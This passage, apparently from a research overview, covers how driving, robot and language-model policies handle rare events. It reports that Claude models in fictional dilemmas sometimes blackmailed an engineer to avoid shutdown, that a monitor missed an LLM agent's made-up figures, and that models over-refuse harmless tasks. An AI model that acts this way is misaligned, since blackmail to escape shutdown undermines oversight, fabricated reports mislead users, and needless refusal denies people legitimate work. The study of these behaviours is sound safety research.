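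The guarantee holds even if the model's confidence is inaccurate. GPT-3.5, an older model, favored the last two answer letters regardless of which options they labeled. It still met its target in a kitchen task, but it had to ask for help in 86 percent of cases, compared with 67 percent for the main model. The guarantee does assume that the text given to the model describes the scene correctly, that the person answers correctly and that the robot can carry out the chosen step. In the kitchen, the main model's plans were right 87 percent of the time, but the robot completed only 76 percent of the tasks.

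It also requires new cases to resemble the calibration cases. If someone calibrates a car's threshold on ordinary evenings and then the power fails across the city, nearly all the new scores may be higher than the old ones. The argument then fails because a new case is no longer equally likely to take any place in the order.

Even when nothing has changed, the guarantee is an average over all cases. Suppose the target is 99 percent and dangerous scenes make up 0.03 percent of driving. A car could act wrongly in every dangerous scene, without asking for help, and still have 0.97 percentage points of permitted errors left for other scenes. A developer who wants a guarantee for dangerous scenes needs a separate calibration set of them, and such data are hard to collect.

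### Why default errors can escape detection

Uncertainty thresholds work when a policy is less sure of its wrong actions than of its right ones, but it may be just as sure of a default error. Suppose the soup was on the left in every demonstration a robot learned from, and the robot still gives "reach left" a confidence of 0.95 after someone has moved the soup. Only that option passes the threshold of 0.3, so KnowNo's rule would let the robot act. Requiring enough confidence before acting to catch this error would also make the robot ask for help in nearly every ordinary scene, because its confidence there is about the same.

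The policy is confident because the cue it relies on is still there. Nothing in its training taught it that the cue could be wrong, so its output gives no sign of trouble. In work by He and colleagues, a diffusion policy still produced a smooth, familiar movement when one camera's image showed a cat or a dog.

FIPER might miss such a case, even if its observation score were far above the limit, because its alarm also requires uncertain actions. Römer and colleagues didn't test it on that arm. In their own tasks the monitor flagged 91 percent of failures, so most of those failures must have involved uncertain actions. It is therefore unclear how often a policy is confident when it makes a default error. Researchers could find out by sorting a robot's failures into default errors and other errors, then comparing how many of each a monitor catches.

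### Checking an agent's work directly

Evidence from language agents suggests checking the agent's result and ignoring how confident or normal the agent seems. Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, built monitors that learn what healthy runs look like from the agent's text, token probabilities and tool calls. They often caught agents stuck in loops. But when an agent made up a figure, the main monitor's score stayed flat because the agent was otherwise behaving as usual.

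The monitors also depended heavily on the model they had learned from. Dubey calibrated one on an agent that used Qwen2.5-7B, then applied it to the same tasks with Llama 3.1 8B. The monitor ranked a failed run above a healthy one about as often as chance would, and it raised false alarms in 75 percent of healthy runs. After Dubey recalibrated it on Llama, it ranked the failed run higher 88.5 percent of the time.

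Dubey's alternative is a set of fixed checks. One recomputes the agent's stated total from the tool results it received. On the same runs, this check caught 60 percent of failures with no false alarms in 63 healthy runs, while the learned monitor caught 54 percent with false alarms in 17 percent. Adding a check that the agent had made every required tool call raised the share of failures caught to 96 percent. When a check failed, the system returned the agent to its last fact-gathering step to try again. Task success rose from 52 to 73 percent.

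Such checks work only if someone specifies what a correct run contains. The agent that reported figures for a company with a similar name would pass the recomputation, since its total matched the data it had retrieved. To catch the error, a check would have to compare the company named in the query with the intended one.

### The San Francisco power outage

On December 20, 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but a car may also ask a remote worker to confirm that it can cross. According to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), the worker sends advice without taking control, and the car then typically proceeds.

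Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. In a filing to the state regulator, Waymo (2026) adds that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. They had no notable problems with dark signals for the first few hours, but at about 5 p.m. confirmation requests rose far above their usual level and the remote workers fell behind. Some cars waited at dark intersections for an answer, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

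The filing counts 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. More than 96 percent ended with the car driving on by itself, and some had other causes, such as traffic jams. The county transportation authority, SFCTA, describes this as over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that is the number of stops, and there were only 829 cars. SFCTA also reports that people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times.

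The stopped cars disrupted emergency services. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents with driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Reports peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service. One stopped Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another blocked a crew on its way to a fire. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold.

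Waymo attributes the delays to the backlog of requests. Experts quoted by Axios suspected that the blackout had also disrupted the cellular network. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety, told Fortune (2025) that the incident looked like an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software.

The cars mostly recognized the dark signals, and asking for confirmation when in doubt was reasonable for each car on its own. Waiting for an answer suits a single broken traffic light, but it failed when lights were out across a third of the city. In that sense the fleet made a default error, although Waymo hasn't said whether a learned policy or a programmed rule triggers the requests.

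### Why help runs out all at once

Suppose 400 cars each ask for help once every two hours on average, and a remote worker needs about a minute per request. That makes 200 requests an hour, or 3.3 a minute, and five workers can answer five a minute. If the cars ask independently of one another, five workers seem to be enough, because the average wait is about 12 seconds and fewer than one minute in 1,000 has more than ten requests.

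Then the power fails, and each car needs help after every ten minutes of driving. If all 400 cars kept moving, they would send 40 requests a minute. The workers can still answer only five a minute, and each answer gets one car moving for ten minutes, so about 5 × 10 = 50 cars are moving at any time. The other 350 wait about 70 minutes each. With ten workers, 300 cars would still be waiting, about 30 minutes each.

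Waymo declined to tell city supervisors how many remote workers it has per car, so the real numbers are unknown. But the example shows why a team large enough to handle independent requests can be too small when the requests share a cause. The same applies to the emergency hotline, which the dispatchers needed while the cars were stuck.

More staff would help, and so would using one answer for many cars. Waymo says it can now mark a whole region as blacked out, which informs every car there and reduces requests. A sudden rise in requests about dark signals also triggers an internal alert. The company says it introduced the confirmations early on as a precaution and is adapting them to its present scale. In terms of the earlier rule, the downside of asking had grown with the queue, but the cars kept sending requests as if answers were still quick.

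The order in which workers answer requests also matters. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, points out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so a worker might have to free one particular car before answering the next could help. Smith suspects that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests can cause longer delays than a shortage of workers alone would.

### When stopping is the dangerous choice

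Engineers often treat stopping as the safe fallback, and for a robot arm above an empty table it usually is. On a road, whether stopping is safe depends on where the car stops and what is happening around it. Smith argues that pausing in an active traffic lane, where a human driver wouldn't, shouldn't count as reaching a safe state, and wants the industry standard for automated driving to set minimum requirements for a safe state. Pulling over isn't always safe either, as the Cruise crash showed.

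Robotaxis have continued to get stuck since the outage. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) describes dozens of cars stranded in traffic after a fireworks display, some of which ran out of power and had to be towed. Another Waymo car drove over a lit firework with passengers inside that night, so a fleet can be both too cautious and not cautious enough within hours. Campbell's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reports that several cars caused traffic jams on November 18, 2026, because they couldn't get through flooded streets. Waymo then paused service in the city, which is abstention by a whole fleet. Pausing service prevents new trips but doesn't help cars already stopped in the water.

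Choosing a better fallback than stopping requires some idea of what is going wrong. A robot arm that has lost its grip on a cup might try again, while one that is pressing against something should back off. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) tested whether a monitor could identify the type of failure from a robot model's internal activity. Two versions of the monitor were right 54 and 57 percent of the time on real-robot tasks they had seen before. On new tasks they were right 22 and 16 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing, so they were no help in choosing a response there.

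Some robots dodge obstacles and keep working instead of stopping. Son, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Diffusion Policy*, fitted a robot arm with sensors that detect nearby people and objects, including transparent glass and things that the arm hides from the camera. A separate controller constantly combines the learned policy's target with a push away from anything close. Dodging can take the arm to positions that never occurred in the demonstrations. The researchers therefore recorded people guiding the arm back to its task after real dodges, and used these recordings to train a model that steers it toward familiar states. The arm completed its task in 91.3 percent of trials with various obstacles.

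The controller reacts to measured distance, so it works even when the policy is confidently wrong about whether the way is clear. But it only protects against collisions, so it would not stop a robot arm from picking up the butter instead of the soup.

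## Training on rare events

A fallback such as stopping or dodging can limit the harm when a policy is about to make a default error. Engineers can also try to prevent the error by teaching the policy to handle rare events, such as a mattress in its lane. They can change its training data, stage rare events in a simulator, or reward different behavior during training.

### Collecting data where the policy goes wrong

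Recordings of good driving contain few examples of how to recover from bad driving. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed an algorithm called DAgger (short for dataset aggregation) that collects them:

1. Train a policy on the expert's own driving.
2. Let this policy drive, and record the situations it reaches.
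3. Have the expert give the right action for each of those situations.
4. Add the new examples to all the earlier data and train a new policy on everything.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, then keep the policy that does best in validation.

If the policy drifts toward the curb in step 2, the next policy learns how to steer back from there.

The bound on a cloned policy's extra cost over T steps was T²ε. Ross and colleagues show that the bound is lower for a policy that disagrees with the expert at a rate of only ε in the situations the policy itself reaches:

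J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε,

where u is again the most that one wrong action can cost if the expert then takes over. In the earlier example with 1,000 steps, u = 1 lowers the bound from 100 to 0.1.

The improvement depends on an expert being able to recover from the policy's mistakes. If one wrong action causes a crash that adds a cost at every remaining step, u can be as large as T, and the bound is no better than before. DAgger also collects only situations that come up while the policy drives, so it can teach a car to recover from its own drift but not to handle a mattress on the road unless one happens to appear.

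### Learning from takeovers

Labeling every step is a lot of work for a person. In *Real-Time Operator Takeover for Visuomotor Diffusion Policy Training*, Moletta, Welle and colleagues (2025) had an operator step in only when a robot arm was heading for failure. They first trained the arm's policy on 20 full demonstrations. The operator then watched the arm, pressed a trigger to take control, guided the arm back to a good position, and released the trigger. The system saved each correction along with the observations from just before it. After 20 takeovers, they retrained the policy on all the data, collected 20 more takeovers from the new policy, and retrained again.

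They compared the result with a policy trained on 60 full demonstrations.

| Task | 60 demonstrations | 20 demonstrations, 40 takeovers |
|---|---|---|
| Rice moved in 45 seconds | 41.0 g | 49.2 g |
| Pen in box, camera on arm | 60% | 90% |
| Pen in box, fixed camera | 70% | 100% |
| Folding trousers, camera on arm | 70% | 82.5% |
| Folding trousers, fixed camera | 70% | 80% |

The takeovers also took less time to record. In the rice task, the mixed dataset lasted 466 seconds, compared with 869 seconds for the 60 demonstrations. Each score comes from only ten trials, though, so small differences mean little. With the camera on the arm, for example, the pen score was 100 percent after the first 20 takeovers and 90 percent after all 40.

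An expert has much less time to take over when a car is about to crash. *RoG-DAgger* (Zhong, Sicking and colleagues, 2026) retrained the SimLingo driving policy in CARLA, using a rule-based program as the expert. In one of two separate data-collection runs, the policy drove until it committed an infraction, such as a collision. The expert then demonstrated how to recover and supplied the plan it would have chosen at each moment of the preceding two seconds.

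In the other run, the expert took over before the crash. Whenever a simple motion model predicted a collision, it also checked whether full braking would still prevent the crash. If so, the policy stayed in control. If not, the program searched for a different path or speed that would avoid the collision, and if it found one, the expert took over. This exposed the policy to dangerous situations while there was still time to correct them. When the researchers delayed these takeovers by 0.3 seconds, the share that ended in a collision with the vehicle or person the model had predicted it would hit rose from 11.1 to 28.0 percent.

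The expert's advice can also be wrong. In the last second before a collision, 45 percent of the standard expert's plans would still have led to a crash according to the motion model, partly because the expert mainly braked along its planned route. Letting the expert steer aside, along with other changes, reduced the share to 31 percent.

After retraining, SimLingo's success rate on Bench2Drive rose from 67.3 to 73.3 percent, and its driving score on the longer routes of Longest6 v2 rose from 22 to 45. In one scene, the original SimLingo kept accelerating into a junction although a crossing fire truck was in view, and hit the truck. The retrained policy braked and moved left. Zhong and colleagues suspect that the original training data contained mostly successful crossings, which would make the collision a default error.

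*TakeAD* (2025) also begins with DAgger-style training on takeovers, then adds preference optimization, which trains the policy to favor the expert's action over its own.

### Giving rare examples more weight

Engineers can also make better use of the rare examples they already have. One way is to multiply each example's loss by a weight w:

L = Σ wᵢ ℓ(π(sᵢ), aᵢ) / Σ wᵢ.

Importance weighting gives each situation s a weight w = p(s)/q(s), where q(s) is how often the situation occurs in the data and p(s) is how often it should count. If rare situations make up 0.03 percent of the data and an engineer wants them to count for half, each rare situation gets a weight of 0.5/0.0003, or about 1,667, and each ordinary situation gets a weight of about 0.5.

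Such heavy weights make the average depend on very few examples. A common measure of this is the effective sample size,

n = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ².

With 10,000 scenes, three of them rare, these weights give an n of about 12, so the weighted average is roughly as noisy as a plain average over 12 scenes. Training is also uneven, because only about one in 50 random batches of 64 scenes contains a rare scene, and that scene outweighs the other 63 combined by about 50 to 1.

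Oversampling avoids these jumps by showing the rare scenes more often. If half of every batch comes from them, their influence stays the same from batch to batch. But there are still only three rare scenes, so the network sees each one about ten times per batch and may memorize the particular mattress and street.

Weights also change what the policy does in scenes it can't tell apart. Suppose experts braked in 3 percent of such scenes. If braking examples get ten times the weight, the probability of braking that minimizes the log-likelihood loss rises from 3 percent to about 24 percent. If the weight is above about 32, braking becomes the most probable action, and a greedy policy brakes in all of these scenes. This is the right choice if a collision is more than about 32 times as bad as a needless stop, so the weight should reflect how bad each mistake is as well as how rare the event is.

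### Choosing frames by changes in the action

Giving rarer actions more weight in training can also make a policy worse. Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues found this with the driving policy TransFuser++ in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets* (2024). The policy's training divided target speeds into eight classes and gave the less common ones more weight. In their CARLA data, the most common target speed was zero, so stopping had a weight of 0.29, while a target of 16 m/s had a weight of 4.76. Many of the stopping frames showed a car waiting at a red light, but others showed it braking for a pedestrian, and the low weight made all of them count less. When the researchers removed the weights, the average driving score on 400 short routes rose from 82 to 85.

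They then tried selecting frames by whether the expert's plan had just changed. They kept every frame in which the target speed had changed by more than 0.1 m/s since the previous frame, or the direction to a point on the planned path had changed by more than half a degree. They also kept a random 14 percent of the remaining frames. Together, these frames made up about half the dataset. The policy scored 5.6 on a set of hidden long routes when trained on this half with twice as many passes, compared with 5.2 when trained on the full dataset.

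The researchers did not compare the two approaches on the same routes, but discarding frames without a change did no measurable harm, whereas weighting by frequency did. Selecting frames with a change might also help against the copycat problem, since a policy that repeats its last action is wrong in those frames, but Zimmerlin and colleagues did not test this.

The expert's behavior in the selected frames also matters. The original expert slowed for pedestrians who were still mostly hidden behind parked cars. When the researchers changed it to brake later and more sharply, when the pedestrian was in clear view, policies trained on its driving hit about a quarter as many pedestrians as before, and the expert itself hit no more than it had originally.

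### Staging rare events in simulation

Reweighting can't help with events that are missing from the data. A simulator can produce them, and an adversarial method searches for the ones the current policy handles badly.

*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* presents such a method, called ADV-0. It treats training as a game between a driving policy and an attacker that controls other traffic. The best attacker chooses a path Y for another vehicle with probability

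P(Y) ∝ P₀(Y) · exp(−J(Y)/τ),

where P₀ is the path's probability in ordinary traffic, J is the total reward the driving policy earns when it meets that path, and τ controls how strongly the attacker favors harmful paths.

Suppose a car in the next lane stays there with probability 0.99 and cuts in sharply with probability 0.01. The driving policy earns 50 in the first case and 40 in the second. With τ = 2, the attacker multiplies the odds of a cut-in by exp(5), or about 148, so it chooses the cut-in about 60 percent of the time. A path that does the same harm but has an ordinary probability of one in a million would remain very unlikely. P₀ therefore limits how much training time goes to implausible events.

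A traffic model proposes several paths, and the method estimates the driving policy's reward against each by comparing it with paths the policy recently took in that scene. The method then picks one proposed path at random, favoring those with low estimated rewards, and trains the driving policy against it. The traffic model also learns to propose more paths that lower the reward, and the paths used for training change as the driving policy improves. A penalty keeps the traffic model from moving too far from ordinary traffic.

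The researchers trained policies with six reinforcement learning algorithms and tested them in five environments, one with recorded traffic and four with different attackers. The policies crashed in 24.0 percent of scenarios on average, compared with 32.0 percent for policies trained only on recorded traffic.

A simpler, rule-based attacker caused more crashes than ADV-0 but was less useful for training. It made a trained policy crash in 69.6 percent of scenarios, compared with 40.7 percent for ADV-0. Yet policies trained against it crashed more often than policies trained with ADV-0, even when both faced the rule-based attacker (27.9 percent, compared with 21.7 percent). This is possibly because a policy learns little from crashes it can't avoid. In a separate test, ADV-0 also worked less well when it nearly always chose the worst path than when it chose with some randomness.

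The paper also proves that a policy's expected reward in real traffic is at least its reward against the attacker minus

V · √2 · γ/(1 − γ) · √D,

where V is the highest possible value of the policy's future reward, γ is the discount applied to future rewards, and D is the average KL divergence between the attacker's traffic and ordinary traffic. With γ = 0.99 and D = 0.01, the subtracted term is 14 times V, so the bound guarantees nothing useful. The evidence that ADV-0 helps in real traffic has to come from experiments.

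The attacker can only change how other road users move, so it can't add a new object such as a mattress, but learned simulators can. *M4World* (2026) trains one on ordinary driving to generate video from several camera angles, then adapts it with a few clips of a truck hauling trees. Given a description of the truck, the simulator could generate the same kind of scene under many conditions, and the synthetic clips helped an object detector find such trucks without making it worse at detecting ordinary objects. But better detection doesn't show that a policy would drive correctly around the truck. In the blocked-road tests, TransFuser++ detected the vehicle ahead and still planned to continue at full speed.

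*OpenLongTail* (2026) converts ordinary dash-cam videos of rare events into matching views from all of a car's cameras. Fine-tuning on these videos substantially improved closed-loop driving, to nearly the level reached with real multi-camera data. Starting from videos of real events reduces the risk of training for things that never happen, although the system still has to invent whatever the dash cam did not show.

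### Adding a reward for safety

Imitation gives a policy no direct information about which mistakes are dangerous. *Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022) adds this information with BC-SAC, a method that trains a driving policy to imitate human drivers and earn a reward at the same time. The reward depends only on the distances to the nearest vehicle and to the edge of the road, with a margin of 1 meter by default. The policy learns everything else, such as keeping up with traffic, through imitation.

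The data came from more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco, split into ten-second segments. To estimate difficulty, the researchers trained a classifier to predict whether another planner would crash or nearly crash in a segment. They could not measure rarity directly, so they used difficulty as a proxy and trained each policy on the hardest tenth of segments. A test counted as a failure if the simulated car hit something or left the road.

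| Policy | Failures, hardest 1% | Failures, all segments | Distance covered, relative to human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior cloning | 5.79% | 3.64% | 98.1% |
| MGAIL, imitation with practice in simulation | 4.21% | 2.45% | 96.6% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 4.33% | 5.60% | 71.1% |
| BC-SAC | 2.59% | 2.81% | 87.6% |

On the hardest 1 percent of segments, BC-SAC had 38 percent fewer failures than MGAIL, the better of the two imitation methods, and 55 percent fewer than cloning. Over all segments, it had slightly more failures than MGAIL, but the difference was about as large as the variation between training runs. BC-SAC also covered about 9 percent less distance than MGAIL. In a further experiment, adding a small reward for progress made up much of this difference with little loss of safety.

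In a sample of 40 failures per method, MGAIL left the road in 8 and BC-SAC in 2. In 15 of BC-SAC's failures and 6 of MGAIL's, another car hit the policy's car after the policy had driven differently from the human driver. The other cars replayed their recorded movements and could not react, so some of these collisions might not have happened in real traffic.

Cloning did worse when trained only on the hardest 1 percent of examples. Its failure rate on equally hard test segments was 7.66 percent, compared with 5.79 percent after training on the hardest 10 percent. A policy that learns only by imitation apparently still needs many ordinary examples to learn how people drive.

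More recent work uses reinforcement learning to improve planners already trained by imitation. Fine-tuning with ADV-0 reduced the crash rate from 35.7 to 26.3 percent for the planner PlanTF and from 39.6 to 30.5 percent for SMART. Both completed more of their routes, though the paper reports some loss of efficiency. However, systems trained with reinforcement learning don't always outperform those trained without it. Zhong and colleagues list Bench2Drive success rates of 55.1 percent for MindDrive, which uses reinforcement learning, and 73.7 percent for TakeVLA, which combines it with takeovers. Their own method reached 73.3 percent without it. These systems start from different models or use different training pipelines, so the scores don't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

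Trial and error is harder with physical robots. Gao and colleagues note in their survey of robot learning that every attempt takes time, equipment and often a person to supervise or reset the scene, and that a failed attempt can damage an object. This makes it difficult for robots to learn about accidents from direct experience.

### Ethical dilemmas for language models

Language models also meet high-stakes situations that their training barely covered. Anthropic found that its Claude models, when placed in fictional dilemmas, sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attribute this mostly to gaps in the safety training, which consisted almost entirely of chats in which the model had no tools. They suggest that outside such chats, the model reverted to what it had learned in pretraining and treated the prompt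 as the start of a dramatic story. Blackmail is not strictly a default error, because it would also be wrong in an ordinary version of the task, but in this explanation the model still falls back on what usually follows in familiar text.

The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples that closely resembled the test, in which an AI did not take the unethical option. The rate of misbehavior, averaged over tests of blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime, fell only from 22 to 15 percent. Training on examples in which the AI also explained its ethical reasoning reduced the rate to about 3 percent, and a larger set of these examples reduced it to about 1 percent.

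The researchers then tried examples in which a user faces a dilemma and asks an AI for advice. The AI has no tools and nothing of its own at stake. On the test, 3 million tokens of these examples (a token is a word or part of a word) worked as well as 85 million tokens of test-like examples.

The two kinds of training differed more on a separate automated audit, which covers a wider range of misbehavior. Training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehavior on the audit, while the model trained on advice had the best overall score. Released models showed a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on cases like the test, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on cases like the test.

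This suggests that training on a rare case can hide a problem by improving the test score without fixing the wider behavior. It doesn't show that just any advice would help, because Claude had rewritten every answer in the successful dataset to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how it should behave. Without that step, the misbehavior rate was 19 percent, only slightly below the original 22 percent. The quality of the reasoning therefore seems to matter at least as much as the kind of situation. Kutasov and colleagues also caution that their tests can't rule out harmful actions in scenarios they did not think of.

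### Events that nobody foresaw

The main objection to all these methods is that developers can train only on rare events they foresee. *M4World* acknowledges that engineers usually define such cases one at a time. If training on one case doesn't help a policy handle others, engineers will never be able to cover them all.

Some driving policies learn very narrow lessons from rare events. The standard scenarios in CARLA, a driving simulator, include emergency vehicles that cross a junction when the policy's car has the right of way. When Gerstenecker and colleagues replaced them with ordinary cars that moved in the same way, SimLingo and PlanT 2.0 had noticeably more collisions, so they seem to have learned to expect such behavior only from emergency vehicles. Two other policies, HiP-AD and TransFuser++, were more likely to respond correctly to deer and zebras, whose long legs look somewhat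 like a pedestrian's, than to pigs and crocodiles. When the lane contained unfamiliar obstacles, all four policies had combined scores that fell to between 11 and 23 out of 100, although they had trained on other obstacles.

But training can also help with events it did not include. Zhong and colleagues tested their retrained policy on the paired routes of *Fail2Drive*. Success rose from 55.0 to 63.0 percent on the changed routes but only from 79.3 to 80.3 percent on the standard routes, so most of the gain was specific to unfamiliar events. When vehicles blocked the whole road, a scenario absent from its training routes, the retrained policy slowed down and stopped, while the original policy often kept its speed and crashed.

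The improvement closed only about a fifth of the gap to the benchmark's rule-based expert. The researchers also replaced SimLingo's language model with a newer one, which drove about as well in preliminary tests but might account for part of the improvement.

ADV-0 tested trained policies, without further training, in dangerous or unusual scenes selected from real driving logs. Policies trained with ADV-0 had near misses in 63 percent of these scenes, compared with 90 percent for policies trained only on recorded traffic. The scenes still involved conflicts with other road users, the same broad kind of event that the attacker creates.

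The objection is weaker where many different events call for the same response, as when a mattress, a fallen tree or an overturned trailer is in the lane, and stronger where the right response depends on a fact that training never made important. Staying still after a collision is easy, but the Cruise car would have needed to treat a person trapped underneath as a reason to do it.

Researchers could measure this transfer by leaving out one type of event at a time. They would train one policy on all the remaining types and another on ordinary driving alone, then compare how often each made a default error in events of the omitted type.

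### Needless caution

Training on rare events can also make a policy brake for hazards that aren't there. *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested for this in a study of pedestrians who step out from behind an obstruction. After each round of training, the researchers retested the policy and adjusted the next round's data to its current failures. Over five rounds, the share of tests without a collision in the critical phase rose from 26.1 to 57.9 percent for AutoVLA and from 39.0 to 76.5 percent for another policy, ReCogDrive. In matching control scenarios, the rate of unnecessary braking never exceeded 1.3 percent.

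That is a good result, but even a low rate matters when the harmless version is common. At a rate of 1.3 percent, a car that passes 100 such places a day would brake needlessly about once a day, and each time a car behind might hit it.

Collision counts alone can miss overcautious driving, because a car that barely moves has few collisions. On Longest6 v2, which penalizes driving much slower than the surrounding traffic, the policy that Zhong and colleagues retrained completed 83 percent of its routes on average, up from 70 percent for the original, so its higher score did not come from standing still. On the *Fail2Drive* routes with harmless changes, SimLingo and PlanT 2.0 drove about 10 percent slower, although neither had extra training on rare events. A developer who adds such training could run these routes before and after to see whether the slowdown grows.

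Language models do the equivalent when they refuse or abstain although an answer would have been fine, like the models that learned to abstain on every question. A similar check for an agent trained on dilemmas would count how often it refuses routine tasks that merely resemble dilemmas, such as deleting duplicate backups on the owner's instructions.
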